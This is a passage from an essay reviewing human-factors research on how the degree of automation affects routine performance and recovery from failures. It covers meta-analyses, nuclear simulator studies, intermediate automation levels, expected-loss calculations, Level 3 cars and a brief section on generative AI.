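Letting work wait helps with a burst but not with a permanent overload. If 25 pull requests arrive every day and the team can review 20, the queue grows by five a day, and the team never gets a quiet period to catch up. The company that He and colleagues studied was closer to permanent overload, since its volume kept rising for months.

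Overload is also easier to hide in code review. Everyone can see a taxi stopped in an intersection waiting for an answer, but a reviewer who has run out of time can clear the queue by approving everything in it. This raises the number of merged pull requests, which the company used to measure its success. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which ones can skip human review. Otherwise, reviewers will have to make that decision when they are busiest.

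## What experiments show as the degree of automation rises

The studies of remote assistants and code reviewers followed people at work, where many things changed along with the automation. In a laboratory, researchers can test the routine-failure trade-off by giving people the same task and changing only the degree of automation.

The trade-off is usually called the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Most of the evidence for it comes from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues write that in their meta-analysis, routine performance improved and workload fell as the degree of automation ("DOA") rose, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse.

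### Turning 18 experiments into ranks

The experiments used very different tasks, such as finding faults in a simulated process, directing aircraft or making decisions with a computer's advice. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers could not average them and converted the results to ranks instead.

Doing the task by hand had rank 0, and the automated versions had ranks 1, 2 and so on. The researchers then ranked the same conditions by their results, for example from worst to best performance. They treated two conditions as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant.

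Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. It compares every possible pair of conditions. A pair is concordant if the condition with more automation also has the higher result, and discordant if it has the lower one. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs, the version of tau that allows for ties is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(N - T_x)(N - T_y)}}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $T_x$ the number tied on automation and $T_y$ the number tied on the result.

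Suppose an experiment compares manual work with a low and a high degree of automation. After the failure, the high-automation group does significantly worse than the other two, which don't differ from each other. Two of the three pairs of groups are discordant and one is a tie, so tau is $-2/\sqrt{3 \times 2}$, or −0.82. If all three groups had differed in the predicted order, tau would be −1.

Tau does not measure the size of a difference. An experiment with hundreds of participants could score −1 because errors rose by 2%, while one with ten participants could score 0 even though errors doubled. Counting non-significant differences as ties therefore makes a small experiment look like evidence of no effect. The researchers acknowledged that they may have underestimated some trends for this reason. They then averaged the taus without weighting them, so a small experiment counted as much as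 a large one.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Rose / no clear change / fell with more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 12 / 3 / 1 |
| Secondary task while the automation works | 8 | +0.29 | 3 / 5 / 0 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 | 1 / 3 / 5 |
| Secondary task after the failure | 3 | 0 | 0 / 3 / 0 |
| Rated workload | 12 | −0.24 | 2 / 4 / 6 |
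| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 2 / 4 / 5 |

### Performance falls after a failure, but does workload rise?

The benefit for routine performance is well supported. The evidence that performance is worse after a failure is weaker but still significant (p = .03), with a decline in five of nine experiments. As the trade-off predicts, every experiment that measured both had a higher tau for routine performance than for return-to-manual performance, except one in which tau was zero for both.

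The evidence for the workload result is weaker than the reported p value suggests. The table in the meta-analysis gives p = .056, just above the usual .05 threshold, but this seems to be a mistake. The same table gives a t value of −1.28 for the 12 experiments, which corresponds to a one-tailed p of about .11 and falls short of the listed critical value of −1.36.

Workload results differed sharply between experiments. In two of them, workload rose with the degree of automation, with taus of +0.80 and +0.91. The +0.80 comes from Endsley and Kaber's experiment, where workload was nevertheless lower when the computer selected the option. Tau summarizes the trend across all the levels tested, so it can be high even if workload dips at some of them.

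These ratings also cover only periods when the automation worked, so they tell us nothing about the minutes after a failure.

Only three experiments measured anything close to workload in the minutes after the automation failed. They gave people a secondary task and found no effect of the degree of automation on how well they did it. Three null results can't rule out an effect on workload, but the claim that workload rises more when a more automated system fails has far less support than the claim that performance falls more.

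Nor does the fall in performance prove a rise in workload, any more than a slow or clumsy takeover does in a car.

The situation awareness result is not entirely separate evidence for why performance suffers when automation fails. Some experiments questioned people directly, but the meta-analysis also counted errors such as following wrong advice, which are themselves a kind of poor performance.

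### When the machine starts choosing the action

Six experiments in the meta-analysis compared systems that stop at analysing information with systems that also select an action, for example software that diagnoses a fault and software that also recommends what to do. In these six, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance.

But only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance. The scores were −1 in Reichenbach and colleagues (2011) and −0.82 in Manzey and colleagues (2012), which average to the reported −0.90, allowing for rounding. The same three people ran both experiments, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. This overlap means the result lacks an independent replication, though it is no reason to distrust the experiments.

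These two experiments also account for much of the general result. The average tau for return-to-manual performance in the other seven is −0.17, about half the published figure.

The researchers' explanation is that people remember what they produce themselves better than what they are given. An operator who has been choosing actions all along should therefore know more about the state of the process when the automation breaks down. This plausible explanation led to more specific advice than the common claim that medium levels are best. If recovery by hand matters a great deal, people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. Designers should still treat this as a promising hypothesis rather than an established threshold.

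In the meta-analysis, return-to-manual performance meant performance after a complete breakdown, when the operator has to do the whole task by hand. This measure also leaves out whether operators notice a mistake when the system keeps running. *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It* (2022), an experiment on recommending and implementing actions in a simulated submarine task, treats detecting the failure and returning to manual work as separate outcomes. Operators could be good at the manual task and still do nothing because they didn't notice the mistake.

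### Very few of the participants were professionals

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning looked at the other four separately to see whether they supported the trade-off. A dash means the experiment gave no result for that measure.

| Participants | Routine performance | Return to manual | Rated workload | Situation awareness |
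|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force personnel new to the task | −0.82 | – | – | 0 |
| Military personnel supervising simulated drones | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | +1 | – | – | – |

Jamieson and Skraaning see little here to justify predictions about complex workplaces. The table contains only one result on how professionals performed after a failure and one on their workload. The meta-analysis reported that the trade-off did not differ between experts and students, but it included so few results from experts that it was unlikely to detect a difference.

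Several of the zeros also come from experiments too small to detect much. Calhoun and colleagues (2009) tested six Air Force participants, who tended to be slower with more automation when the automation was unreliable (p = .16). Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment had three people in each condition, and participants tended to perform worse with the most automated support (p = .07).

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested 20 experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. The controllers did better with the aid in normal situations (p = .01), but tended to do better without it when it was unreliable (p = .14). Both results are consistent with the trade-off, so the zeros that the meta-analysis recorded for this experiment on every measure don't show that professionals are unaffected by it.

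Balfe and colleagues also tested professionals, in this case signallers, and the results were consistent with the benefits of automation in normal operation. But the automation never failed, so the experiment doesn't show how using it would have affected the signallers during a failure.

### Eight crews and a stuck valve

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, studied eight three-person crews of licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the behaviour of an entire plant. The crews used a computerized system that helps operators carry out written procedures. Each crew worked by hand and with three degrees of automation, facing a different version of the scenario each time.

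The scenario had three phases:

1. The crew spent about half an hour testing the pressure relief system, which involved opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The crew could deal with this by closing another valve, called a block valve.
2. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant, such as a leak or an electrical fault, brought the relief system into use. The crew now had to close the block valve quickly, to keep the temperature from dropping fast and the plant from losing coolant.
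3. The reactor shut down automatically. The relief system opened again, and the crew had to deal with the stuck valve once more.

The degree of automation had no detectable effect on how quickly the crews responded, how well they performed or how much workload they reported. Their measured situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts.

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 presentation of the results, reports that the degree of automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in the awareness scores. Contrary to these scores, the operators reported worse cooperation with the system and more trouble from being out of the loop as automation increased. Both effects were statistically significant.

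The presentation also describes an experiment in a French simulator, where more automated procedures made routine performance more efficient but had no effect on performance after a failure, on awareness or on workload. This is weak evidence about how professional crews cope, because the participants worked alone and could choose not to use the system. They were also mostly engineers, although a table in the same presentation lists them as licensed operators.

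### Was it a test of automation failure?

Wickens and colleagues object that the failure was a stuck valve in the plant, while the trade-off concerns what happens when the automation stops or makes mistakes. A system that helps people manage faults and keeps working might well improve their response to a fault, so there was no particular reason to expect worse performance.

This objection is mostly right, but the distinction is not perfectly clean. The stuck valve kept the conditions for the next step in the procedure from being met, so the automation could not continue. In that sense it had reached its limits, which is one kind of automation failure. But the operators did not have to cope with wrong advice or the sudden loss of the whole system. The experiment mainly shows what a procedure system does for a crew with a process fault, and provides much less evidence about crews whose procedure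 system has failed.

The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, so it can't show whether more automation gave the crews a benefit that might have led to problems later. The researchers had collected the data in 2002 for other purposes, which helps explain why the design doesn't match the theory they later used the data to test.

The finding on situation awareness depends on an unusual questionnaire. After the scenario, operators rated how important process parameters had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open or closed. Operators may also have answered using an understanding they only reached by the end of the scenario.

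The questionnaire's designers based it on an earlier method that tracked where operators looked. In two studies, scores from that method correlated moderately with scores from a test in which operators answer questions while the simulation is interrupted. This partly supports the earlier method, but the questionnaire still needs its own comparison. Until then, the result is better evidence that operators understood what mattered than that they followed what was happening.

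Jamieson and Skraaning can fairly complain of a double standard, since the meta-analysis used operators' errors as a measure of awareness. This weakens the awareness evidence on both sides, but the questionnaire still does not measure what operators knew when the valve stuck.

### Eight crews may be too few

With only eight crews, a real difference in performance could easily go undetected. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), a reply to Wickens and colleagues, Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions and reanalysed the data with two more scenarios from the same series of experiments. The effects on response time (p = .78) and task performance (p = .70) were still far from significant.

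The larger analysis had a reported statistical power of 0.94, meaning a 94% chance of detecting an effect of a certain size if it exists. An experiment that would almost certainly detect a large effect may still have little chance of detecting a small one that would matter in a nuclear plant. The larger analysis therefore only makes it unlikely that this kind of automation has a large effect on this kind of fault.

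Repetition could also have hidden an effect, because every crew faced a stuck relief valve in each version of the scenario. People often miss the first failure of an automated system and get better at detecting later ones. The researchers randomized the order of the conditions, so practice should not have favoured any one degree of automation, but it could have made differences between them harder to see. However, many crews did not simply learn the answer. Some found the block valve solution, some tried less useful approaches, and others never solved the problem.

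The operators' ratings deserve more weight than Jamieson and Skraaning give them, because the operators felt that higher degrees of automation left them out of the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning are right that opinions can reflect dislike of an unfamiliar system, and the trade-off is a claim about performance rather than feelings. But the operators may have compensated with extra effort or good teamwork, or the scenario may not have been demanding enough for the problem to affect their performance. Another experiment, in which the procedure system itself fails, could test this.

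### Degrees are hard to rank in a real plant

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that degree of automation means much outside the laboratory. Their presentation describes a 1998 simulator study in which two process experts and a nuclear engineer developed six realistic scenarios and classified them by level of automation. The researchers later tried to confirm those classifications using records of what the plant's automatic devices had done.

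The researchers counted how often and for how long controllers, protection systems and automatic programs were active, then subtracted the work operators did by hand. None of the calculations reproduced the experts' classification. Depending on the index they chose, the researchers could justify almost any ranking of the scenarios.

This is a more practical version of the earlier problem with combining level and stage. In a laboratory, an experimenter can build three versions of one system and know which ones automate more. But a real plant has many automatic devices that switch on and off independently, and the amount of automation changes with the situation.

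Airlines have had similar trouble. According to a 2013 report that Jamieson and Skraaning cite, several airlines based policies on a simple hierarchy of automation levels and later abandoned it. Pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic thrust and flight computer in different ways, and these combinations do not form a single scale from less to more automation. The revised policies let pilots choose a suitable combination.

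None of this refutes the trade-off where it is clear which system is more automated. For example, if an upgrade makes the same software choose an action that operators used to choose, the degree of automation has gone up. But a designer comparing two complete control rooms may have no defensible way to say which is more automated, and then can't use the trade-off to make a prediction.

### What counts as an automation failure

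The argument over the stuck valve led to a broader one about the failures that researchers study. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that definitions have been too narrow or too broad to tell researchers which failures are suitable for testing predictions. They used aviation accidents and incidents to develop a classification with three main groups:

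- **Elementary failures:** one function stops working, for example because of a programming error or a loss of power.
- **Systemic failures:** the parts of a larger system interact badly. A sensor may supply false data, or the automation may work as intended in conditions for which nobody designed it.
- **Interaction breakdowns:** the automation's design doesn't suit the people who use it, for example because it hides its mode or gives misleading advice.

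Automation can fail by acting on false information, as in the Nord 262 accident, where a broken hose led a safety device to act on the wrong engine. An experiment that only switches off the automation can't show how a crew copes with such a failure.

Skraaning and Jamieson suspected that experiments rely almost entirely on a sudden, unexplained loss of automation. Kanaan and Donmez's (2024) review of research on automated vehicles partly contradicts this. Most of the studies used unexpected modes of operation, a kind of interaction breakdown. But Kanaan and Donmez also found little variety, and only two studies included a systemic failure.

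van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, proposed a complementary classification. They argue that operators care mainly about what the automation does for them, so any fault that removes its support is an automation failure from their point of view. By that standard, the stuck valve in the nuclear experiment has a stronger claim to count.

*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) focuses on how the display conveys what the automation is doing rather than on the kind of failure. This focus matters most when the automation works as designed but an accident still happens. A display that clearly shows the automation's state could help with many kinds of failure, however researchers classify them.

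The classification mainly lacks evidence that people respond differently to its categories. Failures with different technical causes may look identical to the operator. For instance, a sensor fault and a programming error can both produce a wrong recommendation that looks correct. To predict human performance, it may be more useful to ask whether the operator gets a warning, whether the cause is visible and how much of the system still works.

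Experiments often make automation fail at random, so people can learn how often it fails but not when to expect it. In many workplaces, failures depend on conditions such as weather or faulty sensors, and experienced operators learn when to distrust the automation. This could make professionals better than students at handling familiar failures, but just as vulnerable to failures they have never seen.

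### What the dispute has settled

Part of the disagreement is over what the trade-off claims. Jamieson and Skraaning treat it as a universal prediction, which should hold wherever automation increases. Its defenders see it as a claim that more automation makes trouble more likely, though not in every experiment, so a single null result counts less against their version. But even a higher risk should show up in the average across enough good experiments with professionals, and there aren't yet enough of them to check.

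Gawron (2019) lists 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, and a later reading of the list attributes 58% of them to operators who were out of the loop. This is good evidence that experienced crews can have the problem. It doesn't show that the problem becomes more common as the degree of automation rises, because the list leaves out flights on which automation failed and the crew recovered, as well as accidents that automation prevented.

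Wickens and colleagues have shown that the nuclear experiment does not properly test the trade-off, and they accept that whether the trade-off applies in real workplaces is still an open question. Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that little of the evidence comes from professionals and that more automation does not always make an expert crew worse at handling a fault, but not that such a crew would recover equally well if a highly automated system failed. For now, it is reasonable to expect more automation to improve routine performance, and to treat worse recovery as a serious possibility that needs testing in the workplace concerned.

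The missing experiment would compare how crews who had worked with different degrees of automation cope when it fails late and without warning. Other crews would face the same situation while already working by hand. The researchers would measure performance before and after the failure, and workload in the minutes afterward. Nobody has done this, probably because it would require many more than eight crews. Full-scope simulators are expensive, and licensed operators are hard to recruit.

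### Applying the results to generative AI

Applying these experiments to generative AI is a bigger extrapolation than applying results from students to professionals. The experiments used bounded tasks, where researchers knew the right answer and could decide when the automation would fail. Participants had also learned to do the task by hand. A developer whose coding agent fails, however, may have to repair a program she has never read, and someone who uses an agent because he can't program can't take over the work himself.

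The boundary between analysis and action is also harder to find. A person who asks a chatbot what is wrong with a program may get a diagnosis, a recommended repair and the finished code in one answer. Because such an answer covers several stages, a researcher would have to restrict the system to create a lower degree of automation.

A complete breakdown is probably the easiest failure of generative AI to notice. A plausible wrong answer is harder to notice, while the system continues to work normally. We can learn little about such errors from the experiments on return-to-manual performance, because their participants knew they had to take over. Studies of people who follow wrong advice are more relevant, but that advice usually concerns a choice between a few known options, which is much easier to check than several hundred lines of new code.

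## Whether an intermediate level keeps most of the benefit

If more automation improves routine work but may make recovery from a failure worse, an intermediate level is an obvious compromise. It would work well if the first steps of automation brought most of the routine benefit and the last steps caused most of the harm after a failure.

We can state this hope more precisely by comparing a middle design with a lower and a higher one. Let $r$ be the loss in routine operation, such as errors, delay and effort, and $f$ the loss when the automation fails. Two shares then describe the middle design:

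$$b = \frac{r_{\text{low}} - r_{\text{mid}}}{r_{\text{low}} - r_{\text{high}}} \qquad c = \frac{f_{\text{mid}} - f_{\text{low}}}{f_{\text{high}} - f_{\text{low}}}$$

$b$ is the share of the routine benefit that the middle design keeps, and $c$ is the share of the extra loss it brings when the automation fails. Ideally, $b$ is close to 1 and $c$ is close to 0. If the benefit and the loss both rise evenly with the level of automation, each share is one half, and the middle design has no special advantage.

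### The experiments behind the hope

In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to a problem. They compared five levels:

- **Manual:** the person decides without help.
- **Decision support:** the system recommends, and the person decides.
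- **Consent:** the system decides, but acts only if the person agrees.
- **Veto:** the system decides and acts unless the person objects.
- **Full automation:** the person has no say.

The expert system then failed, and people had to decide by themselves. Those who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand, and those at the middle levels fell in between. Slower decisions went together with lower situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that automation had shifted people from active to passive processing of information. For example, people who are given a route only have to find it acceptable, without comparing the alternatives as they would if they planned it themselves.

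This experiment supports only half of the hope. The 2014 meta-analysis included no result on routine performance from it and recorded no clear change in workload, so we can't calculate $b$. Performance after automation failed also suffered at the middle levels. The experiment's tau for return-to-manual performance was −0.84, the value it would have if manual work ranked first, full automation ranked last and the three middle levels tied. Seven of the ten pairs would then be discordant and three tied, giving $-7/\sqrt{10 \times 7}$.

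Endsley and Kaber's later experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, is even less encouraging. In normal operation, people benefited most when the computer carried out the actions. But when the automation failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered worse. A designer who left the actions to people to protect recovery would therefore also lose the largest benefit.

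When the person and the computer generated options together, performance was significantly worse than when either did it alone. This compromise had a negative $b$ because people performed better without help. Sharing the task may have hurt performance because people had to read and judge the computer's options as well as think of their own.

### How much a middle level kept in one experiment

According to the meta-analysis, each step up in automation seems to add some risk to recovery. But its ranks don't show how large each step is, so the added risk could still be tiny at first and large near the top.

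In *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015) measured both routine operation and recovery in seconds. Sixteen employees of Idaho National Laboratory, four of whom had experience as process operators, ran a simulated chemical plant. They had to keep seven values, such as tank levels and concentrations, within range while customers changed their orders and pumps developed faults.

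At the middle level, the software monitored the plant and proposed a remedy when a value was about to leave its range. The operator could confirm the proposal, ignore it or adjust the plant by hand. The table shows the average number of seconds per minute that the plant was out of range at this level and at the two extremes. The last column gives the gain or loss at the middle level as a share of the gain or loss under full automation.

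| | Manual | Middle | Automatic | Middle level's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minute before an order changed | 5.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 72% of the benefit |
| Minute of the changeover | 10.6 | 8.1 | 4.3 | 40% of the benefit |
| Minute after production resumed | 8.0 | 6.7 | 1.0 | 19% of the benefit |
| Minute after a fault | 5.8 | 7.0 | 16.7 | 11% of the cost |

After a fault, operators did almost as well with the intermediate level of automation as they did by hand. In steady operation, they got most of the benefit of full automation. But when an order changed and the workload rose, the intermediate level kept less than half of that benefit, probably because someone still had to confirm or make each adjustment. A designer who tested only steady operation would greatly overestimate how much the intermediate level helps.

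Recovery with full automation may have been slow because operators had to switch any pump in automatic mode to manual before adjusting it, which took time even if they knew exactly what was wrong. Loss of awareness doesn't obviously explain the delay, since people at all three levels remembered recent events about equally well. Their average scores out of 6 were 5.81 (manual), 5.74 (intermediate) and 5.73 (automatic).

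Le Blanc and colleagues reported these averages without significance tests, and the sample was small. The last row mixes failures of the automation with process faults, such as a pump gradually losing flow. Each person met about 32 faults over four days, so they had good reason to expect the next one. An operator who has gone months without a fault might recover much worse, particularly with full automation.

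### Does approving a recommendation count as involvement?

The meta-analysis advises keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions, but that advice is hard to apply without knowing what counts as involvement. A person who presses "confirm" has formally chosen the action but may have thought little about it.

One of the two experiments behind the advice tested this. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 56 engineering students supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a fault occurred, they had to identify the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand during the minute that the repair took. One group worked without an aid. The others had one of three aids:

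- **Diagnosis:** the aid named the fault, and the student worked out what to do.
- **Recommendation:** the aid also listed the necessary actions, and the student carried them out.
- **Approval:** the aid named the fault and listed the actions, then carried them out itself if the student confirmed.

The students first worked by hand for 40 minutes, then with their aid for two hours, and then by hand again. When they returned to manual work, the diagnosis and recommendation groups kept the oxygen level in range considerably better than at the start, presumably because of practice. The approval group did slightly worse than at the start, so approving every plan had not given these students the same benefit as carrying the plans out.

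Manzey and colleagues describe the evidence for this difference as weak. The difference appeared in how well the students controlled the oxygen level, but not in how quickly or accurately they identified faults. It also doesn't fit the meta-analysis's claim that recovery suffers when the machine starts selecting actions. The recommendation group had not had to select actions, and it still improved. The drop came when the aid took over carrying out the actions, as in Endsley and Kaber's experiment.

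The advice should therefore give carrying out actions at least as much weight as choosing them. But an operator who carries out every action loses some of the routine benefit. In the life-support experiment, the approval group identified faults in 21 seconds on average, compared with about 28 in the other two aided groups. It also kept the oxygen level in range better, as expected, since only its aid helped to control oxygen.

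Carrying out the actions themselves did not protect students from accepting a wrong diagnosis. Near the end of the two hours, each aid misdiagnosed a fault for the first time. In the diagnosis group, 43% of students accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 50% in the recommendation group and 36% in the approval group, but these differences were not significant. Of the 14 students working without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

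Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. The 18 spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the mistake. A log showing that an operator opened the right displays before approving an action is therefore poor evidence that the operator understood them.

Earlier experiments had mixed results. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots used an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Wrong information hurt their performance more when the aid also recommended an action than when it only described the icing. But in a study by Lorenz and colleagues (2002), people recovered better from a breakdown after using an aid that acted unless they vetoed it than after using one that only recommended actions. The veto group had spent more time checking the diagnoses.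 It also worked under different time pressure, so we can't attribute the better recovery to the veto itself.

Keeping the final decision may also help operators respond faster to their other tasks. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) tested 12 pilots as they flew a simulated aircraft, watched lights and gauges, and attacked targets on the ground. In one condition, the computer found and identified each target, and the pilot released the weapon. In another, the computer released the weapon too. Pilots responded faster to the lights and gauges when they released the weapon themselves, even though this gave them an extra task.

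Pilots in Hancock's fully automated condition had an extra task, however. They knew they would have to report how many targets the computer had correctly destroyed, so they had to keep count while watching the gauges. The result shows that approving an action can be less of a burden than supervising a machine that acts alone. We can't tell from it how well the pilots would have taken over targeting after a breakdown.

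Approving the machine's actions seems to do little, by itself, to prepare the operator for a breakdown. The middle level in the chemical plant also had a "confirm" button, but people could adjust the plant by hand throughout, and they recovered well. A designer can check for this problem by listing what the operator would still do if the machine needed no approval. If the list is empty, the operator will be inexperienced at the task when the machine breaks down.

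### Weighing routine losses against rare failures

A middle level of automation can still be the best choice even if it has drawbacks when failures occur. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) offers a way to make such decisions by comparing the expected value of leaving failure detection to a person or to a machine. The method requires the probability that a failure occurs, the probability that each will miss a failure or raise a false alarm, and the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions.

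A simpler version of the same idea can compare levels of automation. If the automation fails in a share $p$ of uses, the expected loss per use is

$$L = (1-p)\,r + p\,f$$

Suppose that three designs have these losses, in any unit that covers both kinds, such as money:

| | Low automation | Middle | High automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine loss, $r$ | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Failure loss, $f$ | 100 | 140 | 400 |
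| Expected loss if $p$ = 0.1% | 10.1 | 6.1 | **4.4** |
| Expected loss if $p$ = 1% | 10.9 | **7.3** | 8.0 |
| Expected loss if $p$ = 5% | 14.5 | **12.7** | 23.8 |
| Expected loss if $p$ = 10% | **19.0** | 19.4 | 43.6 |

With these invented numbers, the middle design keeps 67% of the routine benefit and has only 13% of the extra loss from failures. But it is the best choice only if $p$ is between about 0.8% and 9%. The high design is better if failures are rarer, because its better routine performance outweighs its much worse failures, and less automation is better if they are more common.

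To find these limits, we can look at one step up in automation at a time. A step reduces the expected loss if

$$\frac{p}{1-p} < \frac{\text{reduction in } r}{\text{increase in } f}$$

Moving from the low to the middle level saves 4 in routine operation but adds 40 in a failure, so it is worthwhile if the probability of failure, $p$, is below 9.1% (where $p/(1-p) = 0.1$). Moving from the middle to the high level saves 2 but adds 260, so it is worthwhile only if $p$ is below 0.76%.

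If failure losses instead rise evenly, from 100 to 250 to 400, the middle design is best only if $p$ is between 1.3% and 2.6%. If routine losses also fell evenly, from 10 to 7 to 4, the middle design would not beat both of the others at any value of $p$. In general, the middle design can be the single best choice only if $b$ is larger than $c$. Since $c$ doesn't have to be zero, the conclusion that no level is free does not rule this out.

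In the chemical plant, the middle level had a larger share of the benefit than of the drawback in all three routine periods. But full automation could still be the better choice. If every second out of range is equally bad, full automation has the lowest expected loss over steady and post-fault minutes unless more than 14% of those minutes follow a fault. If a second out of range did 100 times as much harm after a fault as in a steady minute, that limit would be 0.16%.

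Designers therefore need to know $p$ fairly well, which is difficult when failures are rare. Suppose the high design in the example has failed once in 200 uses. The best estimate of $p$ is 0.5%, which favours the high design, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01% to 2.8%, which includes values that favour the middle one. The designer would need about 390 uses without a failure to be 95% confident that $p$ is below 0.76%, and about three million to be equally confident that it is below one in a million. A software update or a new operating environment could also make the old data misleading.

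The failure loss is just as hard to know, because it depends on how people respond to failures they have rarely experienced. It may grow as $p$ falls, since operators who rarely see a failure get less practice and stop expecting one. The formula above also uses the same $p$ for every design, although a system that does more may fail more often. The formula treats one loss of 400 as equal to a hundred losses of 4. This is reasonable for spoiled chemicals, but a regulator may refuse to accept a rare disaster in exchange for many small improvements.

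### Level 3 cars as a test

Carmakers face this choice with conditional automation, Level 3 on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale. A Level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions. Unlike at Level 2, the driver may look away and do something else, but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car does not depend on the driver to take over within its operating conditions.

Level 3 is in the middle of the scale, but it differs from the intermediate levels in the experiments because the driver doesn't choose, approve or carry out any action while the system is on. The system is limited mainly in where and when it works. It therefore removes the involvement that seems to help recovery but still relies on the driver to recover, often within seconds.

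The engineer David Kaber has argued that Level 3 should involve the human more, particularly in navigation, monitoring the surroundings, and monitoring and correcting the system, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. This might well improve takeovers. But a driver who has to monitor the road can't read a book, and Vasta and Biondi found no overall reduction in workload for drivers supervising a partially automated car. Kaber's version could therefore lose most of the benefit that people would pay for.

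Regulators and carmakers have instead tried to limit the harm by restricting when and where the system can be used. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), Level 3 systems worked until recently only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. In the ten seconds that a distracted driver may need to take over properly, a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h, where it also has 4.7 times as much kinetic energy. A low speed limit makes a failed takeover less dangerous, but it also means drivers can't use the system when motorway traffic is flowing freely.

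Buyers were asked to pay €6,000 to €7,000 for a Level 3 system that worked in few places and regularly switched itself off. BMW is dropping its system from the 2026 update of the 7 Series, and its head of development said in March that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable. S&P Global expected Mercedes-Benz to drop its system from the 2026 updates of the S-Class and EQS. Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, shelved its programme in 2025. TimesLIVE's *Ford to offer its first hands-off driver-assistance system in 2028* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes that decision to high costs, technological challenges and doubts about customer demand.

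Liability was another obstacle. According to S&P Global, the manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system is driving, whereas the driver stays responsible at Level 2. In terms of the expected-loss rule, moving to Level 3 gives the driver most of the routine benefit and the manufacturer much of the failure loss, so a manufacturer may reject the design with the lowest total loss. These withdrawals show that the companies did not expect the product to be profitable, which makes them weak evidence about how well drivers recover.

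Many manufacturers are putting more effort into "Level 2+" systems, which can do much of the driving, in some cases hands-free, while the driver keeps watching. Mercedes-Benz planned to introduce a driver-assistance system that covers whole trips in some Californian cities in December 2026, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. Such systems let manufacturers avoid liability but still require the driver to supervise, which people do poorly.

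The rules differ by level and by country. A United Nations regulation now allows Level 3 driving at up to 130 km/h with automated lane changes, but each country has to adopt it into national law. S&P Global counts only a few that have, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic. A separate regulation allows hands-free Level 2 driving on motorways if the car constantly monitors the driver. China prohibits hands-free driving at both levels, while the United States never formally prohibited it.

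Other manufacturers are still pursuing Level 3. Volkswagen has introduced it on two models that it won't sell in the West, according to Carscoops' *Volkswagen's Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See* (2026). Ford plans to offer it on a new electric platform from 2028, for an extra fee and only on certain highways. Drivers will have to take back control when the car prompts them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *At CES, Automakers Push Software-Defined Vehicles and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

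General Motors also plans to introduce a system in 2028, starting with the Cadillac Escalade IQ. It plans to extend the system to large SUVs, pickups and crossovers later, but has not said when (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*).

Ford and General Motors could make Level 3 cheaper and more widely available, which would address the complaints about price and usefulness. But the takeover problem could get harder as the systems improve. Frequent takeovers give drivers practice but leave them little reason to pay for the system. If drivers have to take over only once a year, the system is far more useful, but they may be unprepared when it happens.

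## Changing the level as workload changes

A fixed level of automation, even an intermediate one, gives the operator the same help in a quiet hour as in an emergency. Adaptive automation changes the level during operation. The operator does more by hand when there is little to do and gets more help when there is a lot, which is the reverse of clumsy automation. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the goal as keeping the operator's workload within a proper band, so the automation also has to provide less help when workload drops.

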